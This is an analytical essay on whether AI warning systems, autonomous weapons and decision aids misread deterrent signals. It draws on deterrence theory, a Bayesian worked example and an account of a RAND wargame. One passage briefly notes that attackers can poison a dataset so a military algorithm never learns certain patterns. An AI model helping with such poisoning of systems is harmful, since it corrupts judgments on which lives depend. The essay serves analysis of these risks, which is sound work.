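# AI Systems Misreading Deterrent Signals Meant for People

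## How states signal threats and restraint to one another

States try to prevent attacks by shaping what other states expect. They put forces on alert, send warships, hold exercises, issue public warnings, and sometimes hold back when they could have struck. An act or statement is a deterrent signal when it is meant to convince opponents that a certain move would fail or do them more harm than good. Governments design these signals for people such as ministers, generals and intelligence analysts, who know something of the sender's past and can ask why it acted. Software now does some of the work of interpreting them. It sorts sensor data, assembles a picture of the battlefield for commanders and, in some weapons, selects targets. A December 2020 article published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan raised the concern that autonomous machines may not be able to understand deterrent signals,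 which tend to be subtle and tied to their context.

People often misread these signals too. In *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), the political scientist Robert Jervis found it hard to name even a mild international conflict in which both sides fully understood each other's views. He put part of the blame on senders. Leaders know that other governments are hard to read, but they assume their own intentions are plain, so they rarely check how a move looks to the other side. Any claim that AI systems read signals badly should therefore be compared with the human record, though that record shows failures more clearly than successes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/19* (2019), a doctrine note on deterrence, lists cases in which aggressors misjudged their opponents, including Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990. But it concedes that nobody can prove that deterrence alone kept an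 adversary from acting, so historians can document failures without knowing what share of signals people read correctly.

### Deterrence and compellence

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Steven Sacks, 2023) uses a standard definition of deterrence from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke: persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of a course of action outweigh its benefits. Jervis divided the costs into how much a punishment would hurt and how likely it is to come. In an invented example, a government expects to gain 20 from seizing an island and to lose 100 if the defender retaliates. If it puts the chance of retaliation at one in ten, the expected loss is 10 and the seizure is still worthwhile. At three in ten, the expected loss is 30 and the seizure is no longer worthwhile. A signal works by changing the opponent's estimate of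 that chance, which can happen even if the defender's forces stay the same.

The British doctrine adds what the opponent expects from doing nothing. An adversary is deterred when

perceived benefit of acting − perceived cost of acting < perceived benefit of restraint − perceived cost of restraint

The last term is easy to forget. Jervis observed that states defending the status quo usually assume that an aggressor is tempted by gains, when it may instead believe that waiting will ruin it. A bigger threat does little to deter an opponent that believes this.

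Deterrence depends on three conditions, according to UK Ministry of Defence doctrine. The adversary must believe that the defender has the means to punish or defeat an attack (capability) and the will to use them (credibility). It must also receive and understand the defender's message (communication). The doctrine treats comprehension, or knowledge of how the adversary sees the world and the defender, as the basis for all three.

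In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. A deterrent threat aims to keep an opponent from starting something, while a compellent threat aims to make the opponent do something, such as withdraw. A state that deters can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, because the opponent chooses whether to cross. A state that compels usually has to begin an action that will stop only when the other side gives way, and it has to set a deadline. An order to go back is also less clear than an order to halt, because it leaves open how far. According to Sacks, Chinese military scholars include compellence in their idea of deterrence, so American and Chinese officers may use the same word for different things.

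A threat of either kind also needs an assurance. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes he will be safe if he stops. An opponent who expects an attack whatever he does has a reason to strike first. In terms of the British formula, the threat then raises the perceived cost of restraint as well as the perceived cost of acting, and the first effect works against the second. So a reader who notices the threat but not the assurance may be more inclined to attack than one who noticed neither.

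### Signals, indices and what makes a threat believable

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that talk alone persuades poorly because a state that would back down has the same incentive to announce that it will fight as a state that means it. Robert Jervis addressed this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Jack Snyder's survey of his work, *Robert Jervis*, describes the book's central distinction between signals and indices. Signals, in Jervis's narrow sense, are statements and gestures that a sender can produce easily whether or not they are true. Indices are evidence that observers believe a sender cannot fake, because faking it would demand too much of the sender or because it is too much a part of what the sender is. A promise to defend an ally is a signal, while a record of having stood firm or retreated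 in earlier crises is closer to an index. Jervis also examined how states manipulate indices, so observers can be wrong to trust them. Most writers now speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead, and use "signal" for both.

A costly signal is believable because a state that did not mean it would find it too expensive or risky to send. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a state can make a signal costly.

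The sender can sink costs by spending money up front that it can't recover, for example on a mobilisation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that the alert in force was burning out large amounts of spare parts. He also advised against lowering readiness that day, because the Soviets would notice at once and take it as a sign. Sawada and colleagues cite the exchange as evidence that officials knew an alert was expensive and informative.

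The sender can also tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it backs down later. It usually does this by making a public commitment, and the penalty is usually what Fearon called audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for breaking their word. Such a commitment places little burden on the sender unless someone tests it. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, made one in 2022 when he declared that an attack on one ally would trigger a full response from the whole alliance.

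Tying hands is less certain to work in practice than the theory suggests. Sawada and colleagues report a fair amount of evidence that audience costs exist, but thinner evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a government. Costs that large are also dangerous, because a leader who would have preferred to concede may have to fight. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds to Fearon's pair costs that a sender incurs in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. Fearon's two categories also overlap. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once, which seems right for most deployments that make the news.

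These mechanisms work only on an observer who knows the background. To see that a leader has tied his hands, an observer has to know who could punish him and whether they care. In an extreme case modeled by Sawada and colleagues, a state commits in advance to a rule about which costly action it will take at each level of resolve. If the state is likely enough to be resolute, the best rule reverses the usual meaning of costly action. A less resolute state spends the money, while a more resolute one shows its strength by doing nothing. An observer who did not know the rule would mistake the spending for a sign of strength. Real governments also make their signals harder to read by leaving some messages vague on purpose, and Schelling described threats that leave something to chance.

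### What a reader has to know about an aircraft carrier

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 shows that the meaning of a signal depends on more than the physical act. China was carrying out missile tests and manoeuvres to intimidate Taiwan before a presidential election there. The Los Angeles Times' *A Judicious Show of Resolve*, published that March, reported that the American carrier *Independence* and its escorts, about 200 miles from Taiwan the week before, were moving closer. A second group, led by the *Nimitz*, had orders to come from the Persian Gulf. This was a show of force, a visible military move that a state wants others to notice and does not intend as the start of an attack. On a chart, however, two carrier groups approaching a coast during a crisis look much like the start of an attack.

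The newspaper thought the deployments were "probably less ominous than they might sound", partly because it expected the *Independence* to stay clear of the 6,600 square miles that China had marked off for live firing. An observer has to know about the marked area to recognize the ship's course as restraint. It also helps to know what a carrier symbolizes. *Aircraft Carrier Or Ballistic Missile Defense*, an academic study of how the United States signals commitment, treats carriers as symbols of American interest and as successors to the battleships that once stood for British power.

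Interpreting a military signal also requires knowing the politics behind it. Robert Ross, in *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, traces the crisis to the Clinton administration's decision in May 1995 to let Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui, visit the United States, the latest of several steps that seemed to signal a change in American policy. In his account, the carriers demonstrated a commitment to defend Taiwan. An official in Beijing who had followed the visa dispute could have read them that way, or as one more step towards backing independence. He would also have had to judge how much political damage an American president would suffer at home for sending two carriers and then abandoning the island, which he could not have learned from the ships' positions.

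Past practice affects how a signal is read even when no carrier is sent. In the spring of 2019, two American destroyers sailed through the Taiwan Strait, the seventh passage by US warships since the previous July. The Japan Times (2019) called these signals muted because each passage had involved only two vessels and no American carrier had made the trip for more than eleven years. Chang Ching, a retired Taiwanese naval captain, told the paper that Washington wanted to send calibrated signals without provoking an overreaction. An observer can recognise that calibration only by comparing the two destroyers with what the navy might have sent.

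A lecture published by The Strand Group (2020) at King's College London concluded that deterrence is specific to its context and that nobody can reduce it to equations or algorithms. The British doctrine does write deterrence as an equation, but every quantity in it is somebody's perception, and the doctrine gives no way to measure these perceptions.

### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

A signal that goes wrong may cause escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, distinguishes three ways this can happen, two of which are easy to confuse. The simplest is deliberate escalation, in which a state takes a step knowing that it will intensify or widen the conflict.

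Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign in Bosnia, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, without intending to signal an escalation. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation.

Accidental escalation comes from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised shot. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force replied with its first raid on Berlin, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

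Accidental and inadvertent escalation need different remedies. Better equipment, training and procedures make accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. They do not prevent inadvertent escalation, in which everything works as it should but one side fails to foresee how its act will look to the other. Threats do not prevent it either, because a state cannot be deterred from escalating if it does not know it is doing so. It needs information about the other side's thresholds, but *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that governments are often reluctant to provide this, since explaining what would alarm them can mean admitting where they are weak. The monograph also warns that real events mix the types. For example, a state that retaliates on a false report of attack has acted deliberately, but the episode resembles an accident.

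Some analysts think the danger is overstated. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history began without policymakers' authorisation. That is a fair warning against imagining wars that start by themselves, but it applies less to inadvertent escalation as RAND defines it, which can occur even when leaders authorise every step. Chinese leaders chose to enter the Korean War in 1950, for example, but Washington was surprised because it had not understood that its advance would lead them to do so.

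### Four automated readers and the human "loop"

Several kinds of machine can interpret signals in place of people. Warning systems connect sensors such as radars and satellites to software that classifies what they detect and raises an alarm if it resembles an attack. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They can do this using very little information. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land, fires automatically if the area is densely populated and ignores the rocket if it is not. That is enough for shooting down rockets, but the calculation does not consider why the rocket was launched.

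Decision-support systems interpret information or recommend actions to a person who makes the decision. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article cites command software that combines many streams of data into one picture of the battlefield. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts, can also serve as decision support. They deserve separate treatment because they process words as well as tracks and coordinates, so they can take a diplomatic note or a leader's speech as direct input.

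How much a machine's reading of a signal matters depends on people's role in the decision, which military writers describe in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person makes the final decision. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person supervises and can step in. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine decides alone. The article links these arrangements mainly to speed. Automatic defences against cyberattack leave people out because waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Missile defences can run fully automatically or with a supervisor on the loop, and battlefield decision support is slow enough to keep a person in the loop. But if the system cannot explain its conclusion in terms that person can follow, according to the article, the person can only go along with it.

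## What it means for a machine to misread a signal

Reading a signal takes four steps: detecting something, identifying what the other side is doing, inferring why, and choosing a response. When aircraft gather near a border, radar detects them, and software or an analyst identifies them as forty fighters from two bases. A person or a machine then judges whether the flights are a warning, a drill or the start of a war, and a decision follows. A misreading is a wrong conclusion about the sender's purpose, drawn from a signal the reader detected correctly. For example, the reader may count the aircraft exactly but mistake a drill for the start of a war.

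Engineers and military analysts have long divided the work in similar ways. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) describes the standard military model for combining sensor data, which separates "object refinement" and "situation refinement" from "threat refinement". Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the information available, which includes both recognising the fighters and working out what they are for. Those two tasks are worth keeping apart because a machine may be very good at one and poor at the other.

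Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, borrows the terms "puzzle" and "mystery" for two sorts of problem. Identifying a vehicle as a tank is a puzzle, because someone can in principle check the software's answer, and engineers can retrain the software if it was wrong. Judging enemy intent is a mystery, because the assessment may stay open to dispute even after the event. China's Joint Sword-2024A exercise was a mystery in this sense. In May 2024, shortly after the inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, Chinese ships and aircraft exercised around the island, and Taiwan reported their activity. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that detecting the exercise did not settle whether it was political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for a conflict.

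Some machines, such as Iron Dome, use literal reading, which means they treat a signal only as a physical action or plain wording and draw no conclusion about its purpose. Their designers, however, have drawn one in advance. If designers program a machine to fire on any aircraft that crosses a line, they assume that every such aircraft is hostile, and that assumption becomes a misreading when a pilot crosses the line as a warning.

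### Errors that resemble misreading

In a sensor false alarm, there is no signal to interpret. The Soviet system that reported an incoming missile attack in 1983 failed at detection. In the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, by contrast, the launch was real, and Russian leaders had to work out whether it threatened them. Better sensors prevent false alarms but do little against misreading, because a machine may detect a signal more accurately and still misinterpret it.

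Deception differs from misreading because the sender wants the reader to reach a false conclusion. It can occur at any step. An attacker can feed a sensor false inputs or, as *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes, poison a dataset so that an algorithm never learns certain patterns. A government can also bluff by signaling resolve it does not have. A bluff works only on a reader who understands what the signal is supposed to convey, so a machine that reads literally might not be fooled. The cases that matter most for deterrence are those in which the sender tries to be understood and fails.

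Writers on military AI often discuss misreading together with speed. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird, treats them separately. Laird warns that combat at machine speed could leave no time to exchange signals, but adds that a conflict full of autonomous weapons would probably be a poor setting for signalling even if the pace did not rise. Slowing a machine down gives people time to catch its mistake, which may be very valuable, but it does not change how the machine reads the signal.

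In the remaining case, a reader understands the signal correctly and attacks anyway. To an outside observer, this can look exactly like a misreading, and telling the two apart requires some numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that on a given day a neighbouring state is preparing an attack with probability 0.02, staging a show of force with probability 0.28, and going about routine activity with probability 0.70. A warning system then detects a surge of aircraft, which has a probability of 0.9 if the neighbour is preparing an attack, 0.8 if it is staging a show of force, and 0.05 if its activity is routine. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the matching probability of a surge, then divides each product by the sum of all three, here 0.277.

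| What the neighbour is doing | Probability beforehand | Chance of a surge | Product | Probability after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing an attack | 2% | 0.90 | 0.018 | 6.5% |
| Staging a show of force | 28% | 0.80 | 0.224 | 80.9% |
| Routine activity | 70% | 0.05 | 0.035 | 12.6% |

The surge has more than tripled the probability of an attack, but a show of force is still by far the most likely explanation, almost entirely because shows of force are much more common than attacks. The surge itself hardly helps to tell the two apart. A show of force works by displaying what an attack would require, so a surge is almost as likely in one case as in the other.

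Now suppose that developers trained the system on records containing no shows of force. It has met attacks and routine activity in the same ratio as before, 2 to 70, and nothing else. The middle row of the table disappears, and the probability of attack becomes

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.035) = 34%

The radar worked, the software identified the aircraft, and the arithmetic is correct. The system has divided all the probability between the two explanations it has data on, an attack and a routine day, and a surge is much more typical of an attack.

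It is tempting to conclude that the system needs a third label. Published models for recognising intent do sometimes use very few categories. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), for instance, labels an aircraft's behaviour as attacking or non-attacking. But suppose the developers keep only two labels, "attack" and "no attack", and file the shows of force under "no attack". That class now has a starting probability of 98%, and a surge occurs in about 26.4% of its cases, which is (0.224 + 0.035) / 0.98. The probability of attack is then

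0.018 / (0.018 + 0.98 × 0.264) = 6.5%

The three-label system gave the same answer, so the error comes from the missing examples, not the missing label. A third label would still help an official who wants to respond differently to a show of force than to a drill, but it would not change the estimate of how likely an attack is.

The system also overestimates the probability of attack when the records include some shows of force but too few. If they appear at half their true frequency relative to everything else, the system puts the probability of attack at about 11%, and at a tenth of their true frequency, about 24%. A system can also underestimate the probability. One trained only on peacetime records may have seen many shows of force and no attacks, and would then give an attack zero probability however many aircraft took off. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) records a broadly similar underestimate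 in a simulated crisis, where one language model treated a rival's nuclear signalling as a possible miscalculation when it was the start of a deliberate escalation.

If the neighbour does attack, the estimate of 6.5% was not necessarily a misreading, since even with an accurate estimate, six or seven in every hundred such surges would precede attacks. To find out whether a system misreads signals, testers would have to compare its estimates with what happened over many cases. This is difficult for estimates of intent because, as Pfaff points out, people may still dispute the purpose of an act long afterwards.

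The same figures show the difference between misreading a signal and choosing aggression. Suppose the state regards an unanswered attack as ten times as bad as striking a neighbour that had no plans to attack. It should then strike once the probability of attack exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A system trained on the full set of examples estimates 6.5% and holds back, while one that has never met a show of force estimates 34% and strikes because it has misread the signal. If the state regards an unanswered attack as twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 21, a little under 5%, and both systems strike. The well-trained system still reads the signal correctly. It strikes because of the relative weights people chose, so adding more shows of force to the training data would not correct its aggression. Goldfarb and Lindsay call the choice of weights judgment, and they regard it as a matter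 of political preferences and moral values in which AI is of little help.

### The same act under opposite rules

More examples help only if signals keep their meanings from one case to the next. That assumption can fail badly, as in the model by Sawada and colleagues, where spending can be a sign of weakness. In the model, a defender holds something a challenger wants. The defender is either resolute, and will fight if attacked, or irresolute, and will give way. Only the defender knows which it is. The challenger decides whether to attack after seeing what the defender does.

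A resolute defender that has made no commitment beforehand must spend enough to make imitation unattractive to an irresolute one. In one of the paper's examples, an irresolute defender values the prize at 0.8, and 40% of possible challengers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. Passing as resolute is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to an irresolute defender, so a resolute one has to spend at least that much to distinguish itself.

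Suppose instead that the defender can bind itself to a signalling rule before it learns how much it will care about the dispute, and that the challenger knows the rule. An irresolute defender can then no longer imitate a resolute one, because the rule dictates what each type does. Any visible difference is enough to tell them apart, so one type need only make the smallest available sacrifice, 0.1 in the same illustration. The best rule assigns that sacrifice to whichever type is less likely to arise. If the defender has an 80% chance of turning out resolute, the average sacrifice is 0.08 when the rule assigns it to the resolute type and 0.02 when the rule assigns it to the irresolute type. The sacrifice therefore signals resolve under the best rule when the chance of resolve is below 50%, but signals a lack of resolve when that chance is above 50%, and the resolute defender then does nothing.

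To the challenger, the same costly exercise means a certain fight under one rule and certain surrender under the other, so no fixed table of acts and their meanings can be right in both cases. Learning from past cases would not help either if the records mixed the two rules. Suppose the defender has a 20% chance of being resolute in half of the disputes and an 80% chance in the other half, and every defender follows its best rule. A fifth of the defenders in each group then spend money, all of them resolute in the 20% group and none of them resolute in the 80% group. In the combined records, half of all spenders are resolute, the same share as among all defenders. A system trained on those records would infer that spending reveals nothing about resolve, even though under either rule it shows exactly which defenders are resolute.

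This is a theoretical result, and fully reversed signals may never appear in practice. The existing arrangements that Sawada and colleagues cite, such as the American DEFCON alert levels, attach preset measures to threat levels in the familiar direction. The result also applies to people as much as to machines. In the model, neither can work out the meaning from the act alone, but a machine that receives the rule as an input can apply it as well as a person can. Sawada and colleagues even suggest that governments could use automated algorithms to commit themselves to a rule.

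### Why machines might misread more than people

In its 2020 report on a wargame with autonomous systems, RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. The case for this view rests on three premises: a signal's meaning depends on context, crises are too rare to supply enough data, and designers build military systems to pursue tactical goals. Each premise is at least partly true but applies much more to some machines than to others.

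The carrier deployments of 1996 illustrate that context matters, which hardly anyone disputes. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an article on signalling and AI, recalls that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, which no one could answer by counting missiles.

The best objection is that people can give a machine the context it needs. A language model can take in the history of a dispute, the text of a navigation warning and a leader's recent speeches together, which is more than most duty officers will have in mind on a night watch. Douglass and colleagues have also put crisis history into a form that software can use, by converting narratives of international crises over the past century into a dataset of separate events called ICBe. Some context will always be missing, such as what a president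 privately intends to do if a warning fails, but human readers lack it too. The premise is therefore a strong argument against a system that receives only tracks and coordinates, but a much weaker one against a system that can also read text.

Changes in context are harder to deal with than missing context. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. They cite models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that broke down in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. People also stop behaving as usual in a crisis, so a system that reads peacetime manoeuvres well may fail when its reading matters.

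Data on international crises are scarce. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, a dataset widely used by political scientists, lists 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, about five a year. Few of them involved modern sensors, and even fewer can have left a reliable record of what each government meant by each move. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from an American policy organisation, identifies scarce and inconsistent data as one of the two main obstacles to compelling AI predictions of geopolitical events. Adversaries add to the shortage by hiding their most valuable capabilities. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider automation especially risky when the goal is clearly defined and the data are sparse, because the machine will then pursue its goal using bad predictions.

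Developers might try to make up the shortage with simulated crises, but Probasco and colleagues argue that simulated data are only as good as the simulation. Engineers understand how a missile flies and can test their model of it, but nobody has a comparable model of how a cabinet decides. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction. Breaking each crisis into many events, as in the ICBe dataset, gives a system more to learn from, but the events within one crisis are too closely related to count as separate crises.

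A better objection is that people also learn from few examples. No minister has lived through more than a handful of crises, and those who manage them well draw on history, politics and a general sense of how people behave under pressure. A classifier trained on labelled radar tracks has none of this knowledge, so the worked example is a fair warning about such systems. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about these subjects, so the small number of crises in a dataset is a poor guide to what it can do. Scarce data can also cause errors in either direction. A dataset can lack examples of attacks as easily as examples of shows of force, and a system that has seen too few attacks might be too calm.

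The premise about tactical goals comes from Laird's commentary for RAND. He imagines autonomous weapons "programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity", which might take an adversary's attempt to signal resolve solely as preparation for an imminent attack. That programming is an assumption, since designers and commanders can give a weapon limits as well as objectives, just as rules of engagement already limit when soldiers may fire. Warning systems and many decision aids have no tactical goals. A weapon might also recognise restraint and attack anyway because its objective rewards attacking, which would be a fault in its choice of response rather than a misreading.

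Better limits have to be written in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that people can specify judgment beforehand only where they can define precisely which conditions call for which action. People often can't do this for deterrent signals, since the sender may be improvising. The article in Just Security describes the result as rigidly following the right rules in the wrong scenario. The premise that AI systems misread deterrent signals is therefore somewhat plausible for autonomous weapons, even carefully designed ones. This argument gives no reason to expect an advisory system to misread signals.

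### The comparison with people

Even if all three premises held for every machine, they would show only that machines misread signals. The conclusion is that machines will misread them more than people do, and Jervis found that people often misread them too. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) point to the much greater stress decision-makers face in a crisis. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, people in a crisis also tend to exaggerate the chance that an adversary is about to attack. If fear leads an official to put that chance at a third when the evidence supports 6.5%, the official has made the same error as the system that was never exposed to a show of force.

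Machines may escape some of these failings. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, names four biases that affect leaders' decisions: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting one's plans to go more smoothly than they will), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgment more than the evidence warrants) and the prominence effect (letting the most salient goal crowd out the others). A program does not get tired or frightened, and it has no reputation to protect. It can also apply the same starting probabilities in a crisis as in calm periods. McDermott nevertheless expects AI to increase the risk of misperception.

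Part of the reason for doubt is that machines learn from people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear weapons, that AI trained partly on human data will carry the biases of states and designers into weapon systems. If analysts in one country have habitually recorded a rival's exercises as rehearsals for invasion, a system trained on their reports will probably repeat that judgment consistently. The paper adds that AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) argues that decision aids bring new forms of bias, which then influence the people who use them.

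Neither side can settle this by listing biases, because a machine may lose one bias and acquire another. A fair test would give people and machines the same signals and background information, then compare their interpretations. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes discussion of how AI affects deterrence as largely theoretical and speculative, with experimental wargames the main exception.

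## The RAND wargame of 2020

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report RAND published in 2020, concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrent signals. Yuna Huh Wong, a policy researcher who designs wargames, wrote it with eight colleagues, including Burgess Laird. They wanted to know how deterrence would change once the thinking behind it was no longer purely human, and how AI might affect the ways countries signal that they may use force. Part of their answer came from a wargame, in which players took the roles of governments and commanders in an invented conflict. In the game's clearest failure of understanding, people could not make sense of a move that a machine had chosen. RAND lists the game's results separately from its judgment about machines reading people.

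### The scenario and the players

In RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described a game set in a future where China is the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All of them have AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team asked whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. They had also speculated that the effect might be fairly harmless, with robots destroying one another and nobody caring or even noticing.

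The sequence of moves comes from Junichi Fukuda's retelling of the game in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. He names South Korea as one of the American allies in the scenario but records no move by it. The machines in his account are either physical, such as drones and shipboard missile defences, or purely software, such as "Laoshi", a centralised system that supports Chinese commanders' decisions.

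Neither Wong nor Fukuda says whether any real AI took part or whether people played the machines. Fukuda notes that in 2020 neither China nor the United States had deployed fighting machines of this sort on a large scale. The machines' behaviour in the game therefore had to come from somebody's expectations of them, whether a player acted the part, the designers wrote rules for it or a program carried those rules out. A person playing an AI system can show how people expect such a system to behave, but not whether a real one would mistake a warning for an attack. Designers can now use AI players instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave them the roles of two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute.

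### From a cyberattack to a missile attack

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that disconnected a Chinese aircraft carrier from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because China had barely modernised its carriers.

Fukuda does not record what the Americans wanted China to conclude from the attack, or what China did conclude. The Americans may have meant it as a warning, or they may have wanted a weaker carrier to fight. In a real crisis, that uncertainty could be dangerous. Laird, in his commentary for RAND, imagines NATO attacking Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invading force from the Baltics. Moscow might think NATO was targeting its nuclear forces, which depend on some of the same networks. A cyberattack on a command system could raise a similar fear. In the game,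 though, there is no sign that either side misread the other at this stage.

Japan and the United States then held a large joint exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, to show that they could defend the islands. They set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy, and China only watched.

The Chinese side may have stayed calm because it recognised the exercise as defensive, because it did not know about the setting, or because it knew and was unimpressed. Whatever the reason, it did not treat a large naval force near disputed islands as the start of an attack. If Laoshi had any part in that decision, the episode is slight evidence against the view that machines mistake a show of force for an attack.

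China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side was confused and saw no point in the blockade, which failed.

The Americans had detected the destroyer and knew that it was blockading a port, but they could not work out why, so strictly speaking they failed to interpret the move rather than misread it. A human government might send one ship to apply limited pressure, and observers familiar with that government might recognise the limit as deliberate. The Americans had no such familiarity with a Chinese AI system. Fukuda lists the obscurity of the machines' "behavioral principles" among the causes of the escalation that followed. That explanation seems fair, but the blockade may also have been a poor plan, which would have puzzled the Americans even if a human admiral had made it.

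After this failure, China began unrestricted submarine operations, a term that usually means attacking merchant ships without warning. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and it sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Fukuda suggests that the operations may have seemed low-risk because they would kill nobody. If so, China, as the sender, misjudged the risk and escalated inadvertently.

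Japan and the United States sent out anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the conflict. Wong remembered the sinking as the turning point.

China had apparently misjudged again how its opponents would react to the loss of unmanned equipment. The allies left most of their decisions to people and were the first to kill anyone, but it is less clear that they misread anything. They may have understood that China was choosing targets without crews and still decided to use more force.

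China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets near the Senkakus. The missile defences responded, but the fleets suffered some damage and casualties. The allies withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The game ended there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers in return if play had continued.

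So China may have mistaken a pause for a defeat. This is the closest example in Fukuda's account of a misread signal of de-escalation, but a weak one, because he does not say that the allies meant their withdrawal as a signal. A declaration of victory can also be an offer to stop fighting. If China meant it that way, the American side was about to miss the offer.

### Full autonomy as a signal of resolve

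RAND lists among the game's insights that players chose different levels of autonomy for their systems to signal resolve and commitment, as they did in the Senkaku exercise. The reasoning resembles Fearon's idea of tying hands. An opponent may doubt that a commander who controls a weapon will fire it, because he could lose his nerve, but a fully autonomous weapon will fire regardless. The players tried to use this property to their advantage, while CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) treats it as a danger, since autonomous systems commit leaders to actions specified in advance "even if they would rather not".

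Sacks considers a case where the commitment is stronger. A state blockades an area with autonomous vessels meant to attack any foreign craft within a set distance, and an aggressor approaches with crewed ships. The outcome depends on whether the vessels reliably do what their owner intends and whether the owner has convinced the aggressor that they will. If both conditions hold, the blockade works as a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable case. If the aggressor is convinced but the vessels are unreliable, the blockade is a bluff that works until the aggressor finds out. If the vessels are reliable but the owner hasn't convinced the aggressor, the aggressor is left guessing. If neither condition holds, both sides are uncertain about what will happen, and the blockade becomes a contest of nerve.

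The invented figures from the first section show how much the aggressor has to believe. It would gain 20 from seizing an island and lose 100 if the defender retaliated, so it holds back once it puts the chance of retaliation above 20%. Suppose it thinks that human crews would fire with a probability of 10% and autonomous vessels with a probability of 95%. If it is certain that people are in control, it attacks. If it sees even a 12% chance that the vessels are on full autonomy, its estimate of the chance of retaliation becomes

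0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 20.2%

and it stays away. For a prize worth 60, it would stay away only if it were about 59% sure that the vessels were on full autonomy. A doubtful claim of autonomy might therefore deter an opponent with little to gain but not one with a great deal to gain.

It may be hard to make an opponent even modestly believe that a weapon is fully autonomous, because the opponent cannot see how it is set. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) points out that autonomy depends mostly on software, so an autonomous weapon looks essentially the same as a remotely piloted one. CNAS asks whether standard signals or markings could communicate a system's level of autonomy. But a state could display such a marking and leave people in control, or switch to full autonomy and back an hour later. Unless something makes the change hard to reverse, an announcement of full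 autonomy is closer to cheap talk than to a costly signal.

Putting missile defences on full autonomy near the Senkakus was also a rather mild commitment, because they shoot at incoming missiles, which almost any crew would want to do anyway. The allies gave up the choice of whether to defend themselves, but China had little reason to doubt what they would choose. China could therefore have understood the signal completely and still had no reason to react.

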